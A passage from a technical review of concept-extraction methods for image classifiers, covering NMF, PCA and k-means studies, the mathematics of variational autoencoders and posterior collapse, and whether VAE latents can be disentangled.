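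Fel and colleagues suspect that non-linear encoding, which NMF and k-means have and PCA lacks, is also important for finding good concepts. If they are right, a VAE should benefit too, because its encoder is a neural network. But when applied to ReLU activations, NMF and k-means, unlike PCA, also produce units with no negative values and use sparser weights. The existing comparisons can't separate these explanations, and k-means, despite its non-linear encoding, did not clearly beat PCA on Inception-V3.

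A VAE's non-linear decoder could also bring its reconstruction error below PCA's. PCA already does best on this measure, but its example shows that low reconstruction error does not guarantee recognisable units.

### Do NMF units help people understand a network?

Matching a region to a unit is a fairly artificial task. In their work on CRAFT, the NMF method that uses image crops, Fel and colleagues tested whether units help people predict what a network will do.

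CRAFT starts with the images that the network assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, so its units can also explain mistakes. For "chain saw", it found units that appear to represent the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential units were for dirt and ski trousers, which often appear in pictures of people using shovels.

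To rank the units, CRAFT multiplies their weights by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records how much the class score varies. A unit's importance is its total Sobol index, the share of this variation that would remain on average if all the other units were fixed. The index includes the unit's interactions with other units. When Fel and colleagues removed units in order of importance, the class score fell faster with this ranking than with TCAV's. The same was true when they replaced NMF with PCA, so the better ranking does not by itself show that NMF gives better units.

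Fel and colleagues then used a benchmark in which participants study images with the network's predictions and an explanation before predicting the network's output for new images. The utility score is their accuracy over three sessions divided by the accuracy of people who had no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

| Task | CRAFT | CRAFT without maps | ACE | Best heatmap method |
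|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a bias in a husky-or-wolf classifier | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Learning how a network classifies leaves | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Understanding errors between two species of fox | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The heatmap methods show which pixels influenced a prediction but don't divide them into concepts. CRAFT's maps show where each unit appears in an image. With CRAFT, participants correctly predicted the husky-or-wolf classifier's output 91–97% of the time, compared with 56–66% for people without explanations. The advantage was much smaller for leaves. On the fox images, no method helped, and CRAFT's users did worse than people without explanations.

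Even without its maps, CRAFT scored higher than ACE on every task. This is encouraging for NMF, but the two methods also differ in how they cut up images and rank units, so the choice of NMF over k-means may explain only part of the gap in scores. Participants did not try PCA, so the benchmark can't show whether NMF's better recognition scores in the ICE study lead to better predictions.

A separate experiment tested whether each NMF unit represents one coherent thing. Participants saw five crops from the same class, four from one unit and one from another, and had to find the odd one out. The 36 machine-learning experts succeeded 70.2% of the time and the 37 laypeople 61.1%, compared with 20% for guessing.

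Fel and colleagues think the choice of layer partly explains why these scores aren't higher. A classifier gradually merges images of the same class, so concepts that are separate in an earlier layer may be blended by the last one. CRAFT therefore takes the 10% of crops that score highest on a confusing unit and runs NMF on their activations from an earlier layer. Splitting units this way raised the odd-one-out scores to 74.8% for experts and 67.0% for laypeople, although only the increase for laypeople was statistically significant. When asked whether a crop fitted better with the original unit or the smaller unit split from it, both groups chose the smaller one about 75% of the time.

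### Later checks on the ranking

NMF has since become a common choice. In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) apply it to image patches to explain why a ResNet-50's predictions are uncertain for some images. They chose NMF because of its earlier results. Some of the units they found responded to blur and other noise, which let them filter out unusable images more reliably than with the network's uncertainty alone. They did not try PCA, so their results support NMF's usefulness but don't show how it compares with PCA.

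Two more recent studies with participants also leave that ranking unchanged, because neither asked participants to judge PCA or NMF units. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) adapted ICE's matching task for 58 people but compared ACE with two newer methods. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 volunteers rated the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as much easier to interpret than single channels.

Tests without human participants give mixed results. *FACE* supports NMF over clustering. On a ResNet-34 and 10,000 ImageNet images, ACE, which uses clustering, scored substantially lower than ICE and CRAFT, which use NMF, when the experimenters added or removed concepts in order of importance and tracked the network's output.

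*Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for a classifier that represents objects as three-dimensional shapes. With 20 units, NMF, PCA and k-means all kept the classifier's accuracy above 99%. But on the study's distance measure of faithfulness, where lower is better, NMF scored 0.83, against 0.39 for PCA and 0.32 for k-means. The researchers chose k-means. They judged interpretability by sparsity instead of asking people, and the network is quite different from an ordinary CNN. The result therefore doesn't overturn the ICE study, but it is a reason to check the choice of method for each new kind of network.

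Fel, Lubana and colleagues (*Archetypal SAE*, 2025) tested whether methods could recover concepts that were known in advance. They made collages of four objects, such as different gems, passed them through a network and extracted as many units as there were kinds of object. For each object, they found the unit that best indicated whether that object was in the picture. On a ResNet-50, PCA was right 82.9% of the time and k-means 76.2%. Semi-NMF, a relative of NMF that allows negative numbers in the directions but not in the weights, scored 83.3%. Convex NMF, another relative, builds its directions by averaging real activations and scored 75.8%.

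PCA and semi-NMF are practically tied here, unlike in the matching task. But the percentages make the test look harder than it is. The datasets contained between 9 and 20 kinds of object, and each picture showed four, so with 20 kinds, a unit that always indicated "absent" would be right 80% of the time. The researchers did not test ordinary NMF because they had standardised the activations, which introduces negative values.

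The same researchers found that two variants of NMF are very stable when only the random starting point changes. They compared the units from four runs on DINOv2, a vision network that is not a CNN, using a score where 1 means identical directions. Semi-NMF and convex NMF both scored 0.93, compared with 0.54 for a common type of SAE. As before, the less stable method rebuilt the activations better, with the SAE accounting for 90% of their variance, compared with 67% for semi-NMF and 55% for convex NMF.

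The evidence for ordinary NMF comes mainly from layers whose outputs are never negative, such as those that follow a ReLU. Many newer networks have no such layer where an analyst wants to study them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that work on these networks has largely turned to semi-NMF, since forcing the activations to be non-negative could distort them. Semi-NMF still only adds units together, but their directions can contain negative values, so a positive value in one unit can cancel a negative value in another. This loosens the restriction that separates NMF from PCA, so the recognition scores from the ICE study may not carry over to semi-NMF.

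## How does a VAE compress an activation, and what information does it lose?

Like PCA and NMF, a VAE summarises an activation as a short list of numbers, or code, with one number for each latent. But it computes the code with a neural network, the encoder, and uses a second network, the decoder, to turn the code back into an activation. The encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, and during training the decoder receives a code drawn from it at random. This randomness helps make the latent space smooth, but it can also make the VAE lose information even when it has plenty of latents.

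Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the VAE in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* as a way to fit latent-variable models to large datasets. They modelled each data point as the result of drawing a code *z* from a standard normal distribution, called the prior, passing it through the decoder *f* and adding noise. The encoder estimates which codes could have produced a given activation.

### From activation to code and back

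Suppose a layer has 2,048 channels and the VAE has ten latents. Training repeats four steps for each activation *a*:

1. The encoder outputs 20 numbers, a mean *μ* and a variance *s*² for each latent.
2. The program draws a code by computing *z* = *μ* + *sε* for each latent, where *ε* is a random number from a standard normal distribution.
3. The decoder turns the ten values of *z* into 2,048 channel values, the rebuilt activation *f*(*z*).
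4. The program computes a loss, which adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on the code, and adjusts both networks to reduce it.

Writing the random draw as *μ* + *sε* keeps the randomness separate from the encoder's outputs, so the program can calculate how a small change in *μ* or *s* would affect the loss. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per data point was enough if they processed about 100 points at a time. After training, an analyst who wants a single score for each latent can use the mean, *μ*, instead of a random draw.

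The loss comes from probability theory. Ideally, training would maximise log *p*(*a*), the log of the probability density that the model gives to a real activation. That would mean adding up the contributions of every possible code, which is impractical when the decoder is a neural network. Kingma and Welling therefore maximise a quantity that can never exceed log *p*(*a*), the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

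log *p*(*a*) ≥ E[log *p*(*a* | *z*)] − KL(*q*(*z* | *a*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

Here *q*(*z* | *a*) is the encoder's distribution, *p*(*z*) is the prior, and E is the average over codes drawn from *q*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only if they are identical. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given the activation, so the bound gets tighter as the encoder better approximates the true distribution.

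If the decoder's noise is Gaussian with the same variance *σ*² in every channel, maximising the bound means minimising the average of

‖*a* − *f*(*z*)‖² / 2*σ*² + *β* · KL

with *β* = 1. Other values of *β* give a variant called the *β*-VAE, in which a larger *β* makes the penalty stronger. Multiplying the loss by 2*σ*² turns it into the squared error plus 2*βσ*² times the KL. With fixed noise, then, only the product *βσ*² matters, and doubling *σ*² has the same effect as doubling *β*.

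For Gaussian distributions the penalty has an exact formula, summed over the latents:

KL = ½ Σ (*μ*² + *s*² − ln *s*² − 1)

A latent with mean 2 and variance 0.01 has a KL divergence from the prior of ½(4 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1), or about 3.8 nats. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.) The mean's distance from zero contributes about 2 nats, and the narrowness of the distribution contributes about 1.8. An unused latent has mean 0 and variance 1, the same as the prior, so its KL divergence is zero.

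The KL penalty can exceed the information in the code. For example, a latent with mean 2 and variance 0.01 for every activation would add 3.8 nats to the penalty each time but carry no information about the activation. *λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) uses a standard decomposition to separate the two. Averaged over the data, the KL equals the information that the code carries about the activation plus the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. Training pushes down the total, so it reduces useful information along with the mismatch.

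### Too few latents, noisy codes and unused latents

With ten latents, the decoder's outputs lie on a surface of at most ten dimensions in the 2,048-dimensional activation space. The reconstruction loses anything that moves an activation off this surface. PCA with ten directions has the same limitation, but its surface is always flat.

Noise in the code causes a different kind of loss. Demisse treats each latent as a noisy channel that carries about ½ ln(1 + *S*/*s*²) nats, where *S* is the variance of the latent's mean across activations and *s*² is the variance of the noise. If *S* is 0.99 and *s*² is 0.01, the latent carries 2.3 nats, enough to distinguish about ten levels. If both are 0.5, it carries 0.35 nats (half a bit), too little to distinguish two levels reliably.

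When the noise makes the codes of several activations overlap, a code no longer identifies which activation the decoder should rebuild. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the decoder's best output in this case, the average of all the activations that could have produced the code, weighted by how likely each was to produce it. This averaging blurs the rebuilt activation.

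Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, split the average squared error into two parts:

E‖*a* − *f*(*z*)‖² = ‖*a* − *f*(*μ*)‖² + E‖*f*(*μ*) − *f*(*z*)‖²

The equation holds if the noise doesn't shift the decoder's average output away from *f*(*μ*). The last term comes entirely from the random draw, so decoding the mean removes it. The other term remains, and it includes the blurring that the decoder learned from training on noisy codes.

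The penalty can also stop a latent from encoding anything about the activation. The latent's mean then stays near 0 and its variance near 1 for every activation, and the decoder does not use it. This is called posterior collapse because the encoder's distribution, an approximate posterior, has become the same as the prior. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues count a latent as collapsed if its KL is below a small threshold, such as 0.01, for at least 99% of the data (*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, 2019).

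Collapse doesn't always lose information. If the data vary in only five ways, a VAE with ten latents can shut off five and lose nothing. In a related result, Kingma and Welling found that adding extra latents did not cause overfitting in their experiments. Collapse is harmful when a latent shuts off even though the activations still vary in a way it could have described.

### The linear case

When the encoder and decoder are both linear, we can calculate exactly which directions a VAE keeps. The calculation starts from *Probabilistic principal component analysis* (Tipping and Bishop, 1999), which recast PCA as a latent-variable model. In this model, an activation is the average activation, plus a weighted sum of directions with random normal weights, plus Gaussian noise of variance *σ*² in every channel. Lucas and colleagues proved that the best linear VAE is the same model and that each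 of its latents lines up with one PCA direction, so we can analyse each direction separately.

Let *x* be an activation's score on one PCA direction, measured from the average, and let *λ* be the variance of that score. The encoder multiplies *x* by some number *c* to get the mean of the code, and the decoder multiplies the code by *d*. With *b* = *βσ*², the average loss (times 2*σ*²) is

(1 − *cd*)²*λ* + *d*²*s*² + *b*(*c*²*λ* + *s*² − ln *s*² − 1)

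The first term is the error from decoding the mean, the second is the error from noise, and the rest is the penalty. For any given *d*, the best encoder has *c* = *d*/(*d*² + *b*) and *s*² = *b*/(*d*² + *b*). Substituting these values leaves

*b*[*λ*/(*d*² + *b*) + ln((*d*² + *b*)/*b*)]

If *λ* is greater than *b*, this is smallest when *d*² = *λ* − *b*. Otherwise it is smallest when *d* = 0, and the latent collapses. The VAE therefore keeps a direction only if its variance exceeds *βσ*². Even then, decoding the mean recovers only (*λ* − *βσ*²)/*λ* of the original score. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) proves this result for any *β* and for a wider class of linear models.

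The four fur and grass activations used earlier to illustrate PCA have variances of 2.69 and 0.56 along their two PCA directions. A linear VAE with two latents and *βσ*² = 1 treats them as follows, with errors averaged per activation:

| | "Fur minus grass" direction | Blended direction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance *λ* | 2.69 | 0.56 |
| Share of the score kept | 63% | 0% |
| Variance of the code, *s*² | 0.37 | 1 |
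| Average KL (nats) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Squared error from decoding the mean | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Extra squared error from noise | 0.63 | 0 |

With two latents, the VAE has an error of 0.93 if the analyst decodes the mean and 1.56 with the noise included. PCA has no error with two directions and an error of 0.56 with one. For the double-strength fur activation, (4, 0, 2), decoding the VAE's mean gives about (3.22, 0.28, 1.75), which is noticeably closer to the average activation than the original is.

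The noise also makes different activations hard to tell apart. The activations for fur alone and fur with grass have code means of 0.20 and −0.20, but each code has a standard deviation of 0.61, so the two distributions overlap heavily. PCA gives these activations scores of 0.41 and −0.41, with no noise.

A linear VAE cannot achieve a lower squared error than PCA with the same number of latents, whatever the value of *β*, because the Eckart–Young theorem also applies to its reconstructions. Wang and Ziyin compare keeping only the largest PCA directions to hard thresholding, a way of cleaning up a signal that removes weak components and leaves the others unchanged. They compare the VAE penalty to soft thresholding, which also shrinks the strong components. They point out that this could be useful if the weak directions contain mostly noise.

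Shrinkage can easily be undone with a formula from Tipping and Bishop, which rescales the mean code to recover the best possible reconstruction. In this example, that means dividing the rebuilt score by 0.63. The direction that the VAE dropped can't be recovered, because the code contains nothing about it. At the last block of ResNet-50, pulling every activation towards the average also pulls the class scores towards their average. A fidelity test would count this as an error, even though rescaling could repair it.

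Whether a direction survives depends on its variance, not on how much the classifier uses it. With PCA, an analyst can keep a low-variance direction by using more units. In a VAE with fixed *βσ*², extra latents don't help, because the same variance threshold applies to all of them.

### Trading information for accuracy

Rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect compression, can describe this choice. The rate is the amount of information in the code, usually taken to be the average KL for a VAE. The distortion is the reconstruction error. A VAE minimises the distortion plus 2*βσ*² times the rate, so raising *βσ*² moves it along a curve from detailed codes with little error to empty codes with large error.

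In the linear case, each direction that survives has a rate of ½ ln(*λ*/*βσ*²) and a squared error of exactly *βσ*², including the noise. Each direction that collapses has a rate of zero and an error of *λ*. For the fur and grass activations, this gives:

| *βσ*² | Latents in use | Rate (nats) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 4.81 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.51 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
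| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.25 |

Halving *βσ*² halves the error of a surviving direction and costs another 0.35 nats. As *βσ*² approaches zero, the linear VAE approaches ordinary PCA.

Demisse measured a similar trade-off in non-linear VAEs with 30 latents, trained on black-and-white MNIST images of handwritten digits. As *β* rose from 0.5 to 1 to 2, the number of latents in use fell from 18 to 14 to 11, and the estimated information in the code fell from 34.2 to 23.2 to 16.2 nats.

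The ELBO doesn't show where on this curve a VAE lies. Lucas and colleagues describe a theoretical result by Alemi and others that, for models with unlimited capacity, solutions with the same ELBO could range from codes full of information to complete collapse. Someone who wants to interpret the latents therefore has to check the rate and the reconstruction error separately.

### Collapse in non-linear VAEs

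The linear threshold is a good guide to when a non-linear VAE collapses completely, with every latent off and the decoder always outputting the average. Li and colleagues analysed behaviour near this collapsed solution and found that it is stable when *βσ*² exceeds the largest variance along any PCA direction, whatever the architecture.

Their derivation treats the data as Gaussian, which images are not, so its predictions need to be tested by experiment. The predicted threshold was 23.78 for a VAE trained on shrunken greyscale photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and 22.15 for a convolutional VAE trained on pictures of clothing. In both cases the KL fell to about zero near the predicted value. Wang and Ziyin had found much the same with MNIST digits. They predicted that the last latent would shut off at *β* = 5.12, and complete collapse came at about 5. As *β* rose towards this point,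 the generated digits became blurrier and less varied.

Partial collapse is harder to predict. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latents on MNIST and 500 latents on CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces. They kept *β* at 1 and tried several fixed values of *σ*²:

| Decoder noise *σ*² | Collapsed, MNIST | KL in nats, MNIST | Collapsed, CelebA | KL in nats, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
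| 10 | 90% | 29 | 81% | 56 |
| 1 | 27% | 125 | 3% | 213 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 369 | 33% | 484 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 696 | 0% | 1,624 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 756 | 0% | 2,680 |

Reducing the noise raised the KL in every case. It mostly lowered the share of collapsed latents, but on CelebA that share rose from 3% to 33% when *σ*² fell from 1 to 0.1, even though the KL more than doubled. The number of latents in use is therefore a poor measure of how much information they carry.

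Training a VAE with a very small *σ*² can produce more detailed codes but a worse model of how the data are distributed. On MNIST, the VAE trained with *σ*² = 0.01 had a much worse ELBO than the one trained with *σ*² = 1, even after Lucas and colleagues reset *σ*² to its best value for each trained network.

Many programs fix *σ*² at 1, often without mentioning it. It is also easy to overlook whether a program sums the squared error over channels or averages it. If the loss is the summed squared error plus the KL term, *βσ*² is 0.5. Averaging the error over 2,048 channels raises this to 1,024, so in the linear case the VAE keeps a direction only if its variance exceeds 1,024. Before training, an analyst can check which directions would be lost by running PCA on the activations and comparing the variances with *βσ*².

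A VAE can also learn *σ*² along with its other parameters. In Tipping and Bishop's model, the best value is the average variance of the directions left out. With one latent, the fur and grass activations would give *σ*² = 0.28, and the VAE would keep 90% of the main direction instead of 63%. Lucas and colleagues recommend learning *σ*², but in their non-linear VAEs on MNIST, between 23% and 74% of latents collapsed depending on its starting value, even though the learned value was always between about 1.2 and 1.3. This suggests that training can get stuck in poor solutions. Wang and Ziyin add that learning *σ*² can't rule out collapse even in theory. For example, if every direction had the same variance, the model could treat all of it as noise.

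Researchers disagree about what causes collapse. Many earlier papers blamed the KL penalty or the approximations behind the ELBO. Lucas and colleagues showed that in the linear case the ELBO adds no bad solutions beyond those that already exist when the probabilities are calculated exactly. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) also attributes collapse to the model and the data. It proves that a latent collapses exactly when all of its values explain the data equally well. Wang and Ziyin attribute collapse more narrowly to the part of the KL penalty that pulls the code means towards zero.

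Demisse emphasises the role of training in latent collapse. As a latent's noise grows, the training signal to use it can fade faster than the pull towards the prior, so a latent that starts to collapse tends to keep going. This is most severe with decoders that can predict much of the data without the code, such as those that generate an image pixel by pixel, using the pixels already produced. A decoder that outputs all the channels of an activation at once can't use earlier outputs in this way, so this cause may matter less for concept extraction.

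The proposed remedies also differ. Demisse's *λ*-VAE adds less noise to the code than the penalty assumes. On MNIST, this raised the number of latents in use from 14 to 29 out of 30 and tripled the estimated information. On CIFAR-10, the *λ*-VAE used all 512 latents, while an ordinary VAE left 173 unused. But on a dataset of handwritten characters, the setting with the best reconstructions produced worse images from random codes, because the encoder's codes no longer matched the prior. Some earlier remedies restricted the design of the networks. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) adds a loss term designed to control collapse without such restrictions.

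### When a curved surface helps

A non-linear decoder can beat PCA if the activations lie close to a curved or bent surface. Suppose that fur and grass never appear at the same position, and that a layer produces four activations:

- (2, 0, 1) and (4, 0, 2), which are fur at single and double strength
- (0, 2, 1) and (0, 4, 2), which are grass at single and double strength

These points lie on two lines that meet at zero, like a V. PCA with one direction has to fit a straight line through them, which leaves a total squared error of 3 out of 23. A decoder with one latent can follow the bend. It could use positive codes for fur and negative codes for grass:

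*f*(*z*) = max(*z*, 0) · (2, 0, 1) + max(−*z*, 0) · (0, 2, 1)

With codes of 1, 2, −1 and −2, this decoder rebuilds all four activations exactly. It is a very small ReLU network, so a VAE could learn it, although noise and the penalty would add some error.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains how a VAE can approach perfect reconstruction when the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the VAE has latents. If the VAE learns its own decoder noise, that noise can shrink towards zero during training. The latents in use then carry almost no noise, and the decoder filters out the other latents. How much better a VAE reconstructs real activations than PCA does depends on how strongly the surface they lie on curves.

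The latent in the example represents fur on one side of zero and grass on the other, like PCA's "fur minus grass" direction, so its lower error doesn't make it easier to interpret. NMF would need two units for these activations, but each would represent a single concept.

A second latent might let the VAE separate fur from grass, but Lu and colleagues point out that a VAE can't switch a latent off for some activations and keep it on for others as easily as NMF can. An NMF unit for grass can have a weight of zero wherever there is no grass, whereas an unused VAE latent contains random noise, which the decoder would turn into random amounts of grass. The VAE therefore tends to use the same latents for every activation, so a latent that represents grass also has to encode the absence of grass precisely. With a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01, this takes 1.8 nats at every position without grass.

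## Do the individual axes of a VAE mean anything?

To interpret a single VAE latent, an analyst usually changes it, holds the others fixed and sees how the decoder's output changes. If only one concept changes, such as the amount of fur, the analyst can interpret that latent on its own. Researchers call latents disentangled when each one follows a single factor behind the data. The VAE's loss only measures reconstruction accuracy and how well the codes fit the prior, and latents that each mix several concepts can do equally well on both.

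### Turning the latent space

Suppose a VAE has one latent for fur, *z*₁, and one for grass, *z*₂. Rotating the latent space by 45° gives the new latents (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2. If the decoder first reverses this rotation, its output stays the same. The prior doesn't change either, because the density of a standard normal distribution depends only on the distance from zero. If the encoder can output a Gaussian with any covariance, that Gaussian can rotate with the latent space, so the KL penalty also stays the same.

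Rolínek and colleagues prove that under these conditions the ELBO has the same value for every rotation. But a rotation can make the latents harder to interpret. One new latent now measures fur plus grass, and the other measures fur minus grass. In their own example, three latents describe a picture of a face by its head angle, skin brightness and hair length. After one rotation, the first latent is 0.75 × head angle + 0.25 × skin brightness + 0.61 × hair length. The code still holds all the information, but no single latent corresponds to just one of these properties.

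As with PCA and NMF, a restriction can reduce the ambiguity. The encoder of an ordinary VAE outputs one variance per latent and no covariances, which its designers probably chose for convenience. This restriction, called a diagonal posterior, makes the noise in each latent independent of the noise in the others. The noise around a code forms an ellipse whose axes line up with the latents, and the encoder can't tilt it. Rotating the latent space can therefore change the loss after all.

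### Why right angles make noise cheap

Rolínek and colleagues' argument concerns the decoder's Jacobian, a table of how much each channel of the rebuilt activation changes when each latent changes slightly. Each latent has one column, which is its closest equivalent to a PCA or NMF direction, but with a non-linear decoder that column can differ from one activation to the next.

If the noise is small, the decoder is nearly linear over the range that the noise covers. Noise with variance *s*ⱼ² in latent *j* then adds ‖*c*ⱼ‖²*s*ⱼ² to the squared error, where *c*ⱼ is that latent's column in the linear approximation. Shrinking the noise would reduce this error but raise the KL penalty, which contains −½ ln *s*ⱼ² for each latent. If the sum of these terms is fixed, so is the product of the noise variances, and training can only change which latents get more of the noise.

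Rolínek and colleagues work through a decoder with two latents whose columns are (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1). The squared lengths are 50 and 3, so noise with standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ adds 50*s*₁² + 3*s*₂² to the expected squared reconstruction error. If the product *s*₁*s*₂ is fixed at 1, the lowest possible added error is 24.5, with most of the noise in the second latent. After a 45° rotation of the latents, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5. They still add up to 53, but the lowest possible added error is now 52.4. It was lower for the original decoder because the second latent had little effect on the output and could therefore take most of the noise.

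In general, the lowest loss depends on the product of the column lengths. Rotating the latents changes this product but not the volume of the box that the columns span. The product can't be smaller than the volume, and it equals the volume exactly when the columns are at right angles. In the example, the best rotation reduces the loss to 23.2. For non-linear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues similarly prove that, at the optimum, the Jacobian's columns are orthogonal at every data point.

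The proof assumes that the encoder's means and the error from decoding them are fixed, apart from rotations, and it minimises the sum of the logarithms of the noise errors instead of the sum of the errors themselves. It also assumes what Rolínek and colleagues call the polarised regime, in which every latent is either collapsed and ignored by the decoder, or in use with a noise variance far below 1. In their experiments, the simplified KL penalty that follows from this assumption stayed within 3% of the real one for at least 90% of training. A VAE with a strong penalty may not meet this assumption. In the linear fur and grass example used earlier, the surviving latent had a noise variance of 0.37, which is not far below 1.

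They also measured how far real decoders were from orthogonal. In the table, a distance of 0 means the columns are at right angles. The unrestricted version lets the encoder output covariances, which removes the proposed cause.

| Images | *β*-VAE | VAE | Plain autoencoder | Unrestricted posterior | Random decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (simple shapes) | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 1.86 |
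| MNIST digits | – | 1.59 | 1.83 | 1.93 | 2.11 |
| Clothing | – | 1.36 | 1.87 | 2.02 | 2.11 |

The diagonal posterior brings the columns closer to right angles with each other on all three datasets, though only modestly on the digits. On dSprites, where the true position, size and rotation of each shape are known, the *β*-VAE also had the best disentanglement score, 0.33 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.12 for the unrestricted version.

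Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, replaces the small-noise approximation with an exact equation. At the optimum, the inverse of the encoder's covariance equals the identity matrix plus 1/*βσ*² times the sum of two terms, averaged over the noise. The first term contains the dot products of the columns of the decoder's Jacobian, and the second contains the decoder's curvature. If the covariance is diagonal, the averaged sum must be diagonal too. But the equation constrains only this averaged sum, so the columns need not be orthogonal at any given point. Allen suggests that this is why VAEs disentangle in some runs and not in others.

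### Do VAEs inherit PCA's problem?

Orthogonality alone doesn't determine which set of perpendicular directions a VAE learns. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) proves that, for linear VAEs, a simplified version of the loss leads to the PCA directions, which agrees with the earlier result by Lucas and colleagues. The directions a non-linear VAE learns depend instead on local variance, meaning how nearby data points differ.

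This result is worrying for anyone hoping for clearer units than PCA's. Suppose fur and grass, with their patterns (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), vary independently and by equal amounts. The two patterns share a channel, so they are not orthogonal. A linear VAE with one latent for each has a noise penalty of 10, using the same fixed product as before. With latents for "fur plus grass" and "fur minus grass", the columns are orthogonal and the penalty falls to 9.8, so training favours the mixtures.

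So a VAE's axes may share the orthogonality that made PCA's units hard for people to recognise. This is an inference from the theory and needs testing on activations. The experiments above used images, and on dSprites more orthogonal decoders were associated with better disentanglement. A direct test would be to train VAEs with diagonal and unrestricted posteriors on the same layer's activations, measure the angles between their decoders' columns, and ask people to identify the units.

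The inference could still fail. The saving in the example is only 2%, and a better fit to the data could easily outweigh it. A non-linear decoder also needs right angles only locally. If fur and grass never occur at the same position, it could ignore the grass latent wherever there is fur and the fur latent wherever there is grass. One of the two columns would then always be zero, and the overlap between the patterns would carry no penalty. The pressure to mix therefore matters most where concepts occur together.

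*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which PCA would find the right concepts. The concepts must be uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along orthogonal directions in the layer. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions, doesn't require orthogonality, but the concepts must be independent and at most one can be Gaussian. Leemann and colleagues doubt that real concepts meet these conditions. Their example is a classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern because most of its pictures of jack-o'-lanterns had dark backgrounds. "Dark" and "jack-o'-lantern" are different concepts, but they are strongly correlated in the data.

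### What the data alone cannot settle

A different prior would remove the rotation problem but not the underlying ambiguity. A square distribution, for example, doesn't look the same after a 45° turn. But Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any prior with two or more independent latents, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the distribution of the latents unchanged but make every new latent depend on every old one.

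If the latents are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can scramble them by stretching each one to follow a normal distribution, rotating the result, and squeezing each new latent back to the range from 0 to 1. The new latents are also independent and evenly spread, and a decoder that first reverses these steps produces exactly the same data. A method that uses only the data therefore can't distinguish the original latents from the scrambled ones, however many examples it gets.

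The impossibility theorem rules out only a method that works for every possible way of generating data. It does not show how often VAEs succeed on a particular kind of data. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires assumptions about both the model and the data, and that researchers should state them. They accept that real data may have structure that favours the right answer, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) repeats the point.

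They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods on seven image datasets, with 50 random starts for each setting. The random start and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without using the true factors. This is a practical problem for concept extraction, because the true concepts in a layer's activations are unknown. An analyst who trains ten VAEs may get ten different sets of units and can't tell from the loss which set is the most meaningful.

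They also found that a stronger penalty generally made the randomly drawn codes less correlated, as intended, but made the encoder's means more correlated. Analysts normally read these means as scores, so two latents' scores can rise and fall together even when the training objective seems to have separated them.

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe the same problem in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), where small changes in the sparsity setting, the number of units or the starting values can produce very different units with a similar reconstruction error. They propose a partial check, which is to train a second model on concepts that people have labelled and test whether non-negative weighted sums of a few SAE units can reconstruct its concept directions. Failing this check would be a reason to distrust the units, but passing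 it would be evidence only for the labelled concepts.

### Which assumptions make the axes recoverable?

Several later papers accept the theorem and look for assumptions that escape it. Most of them use the orthogonality that Rolínek and colleagues identified. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, show that as the decoder's noise approaches zero, the best achievable ELBO approaches the log-likelihood minus a penalty:

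Σ ln ‖*c*ⱼ‖ − ln |det *J*|

Here *J* is the Jacobian and |det *J*| is the volume that its columns span, so the penalty is zero exactly when the columns are orthogonal. Among decoders that explain the data equally well, the VAE objective therefore favours orthogonal ones. If the process that generated the data was itself orthogonal, this can recover the true factors. On images of simple shapes, the latents of Reizinger and colleagues' best VAE had correlations of 0.93 to 0.996 with the true horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. They chose these factors because they expected them to satisfy the orthogonality assumption. Their proof also requires as many latents as data values, but a VAE that compresses 2,048 channels to ten latents has far fewer.

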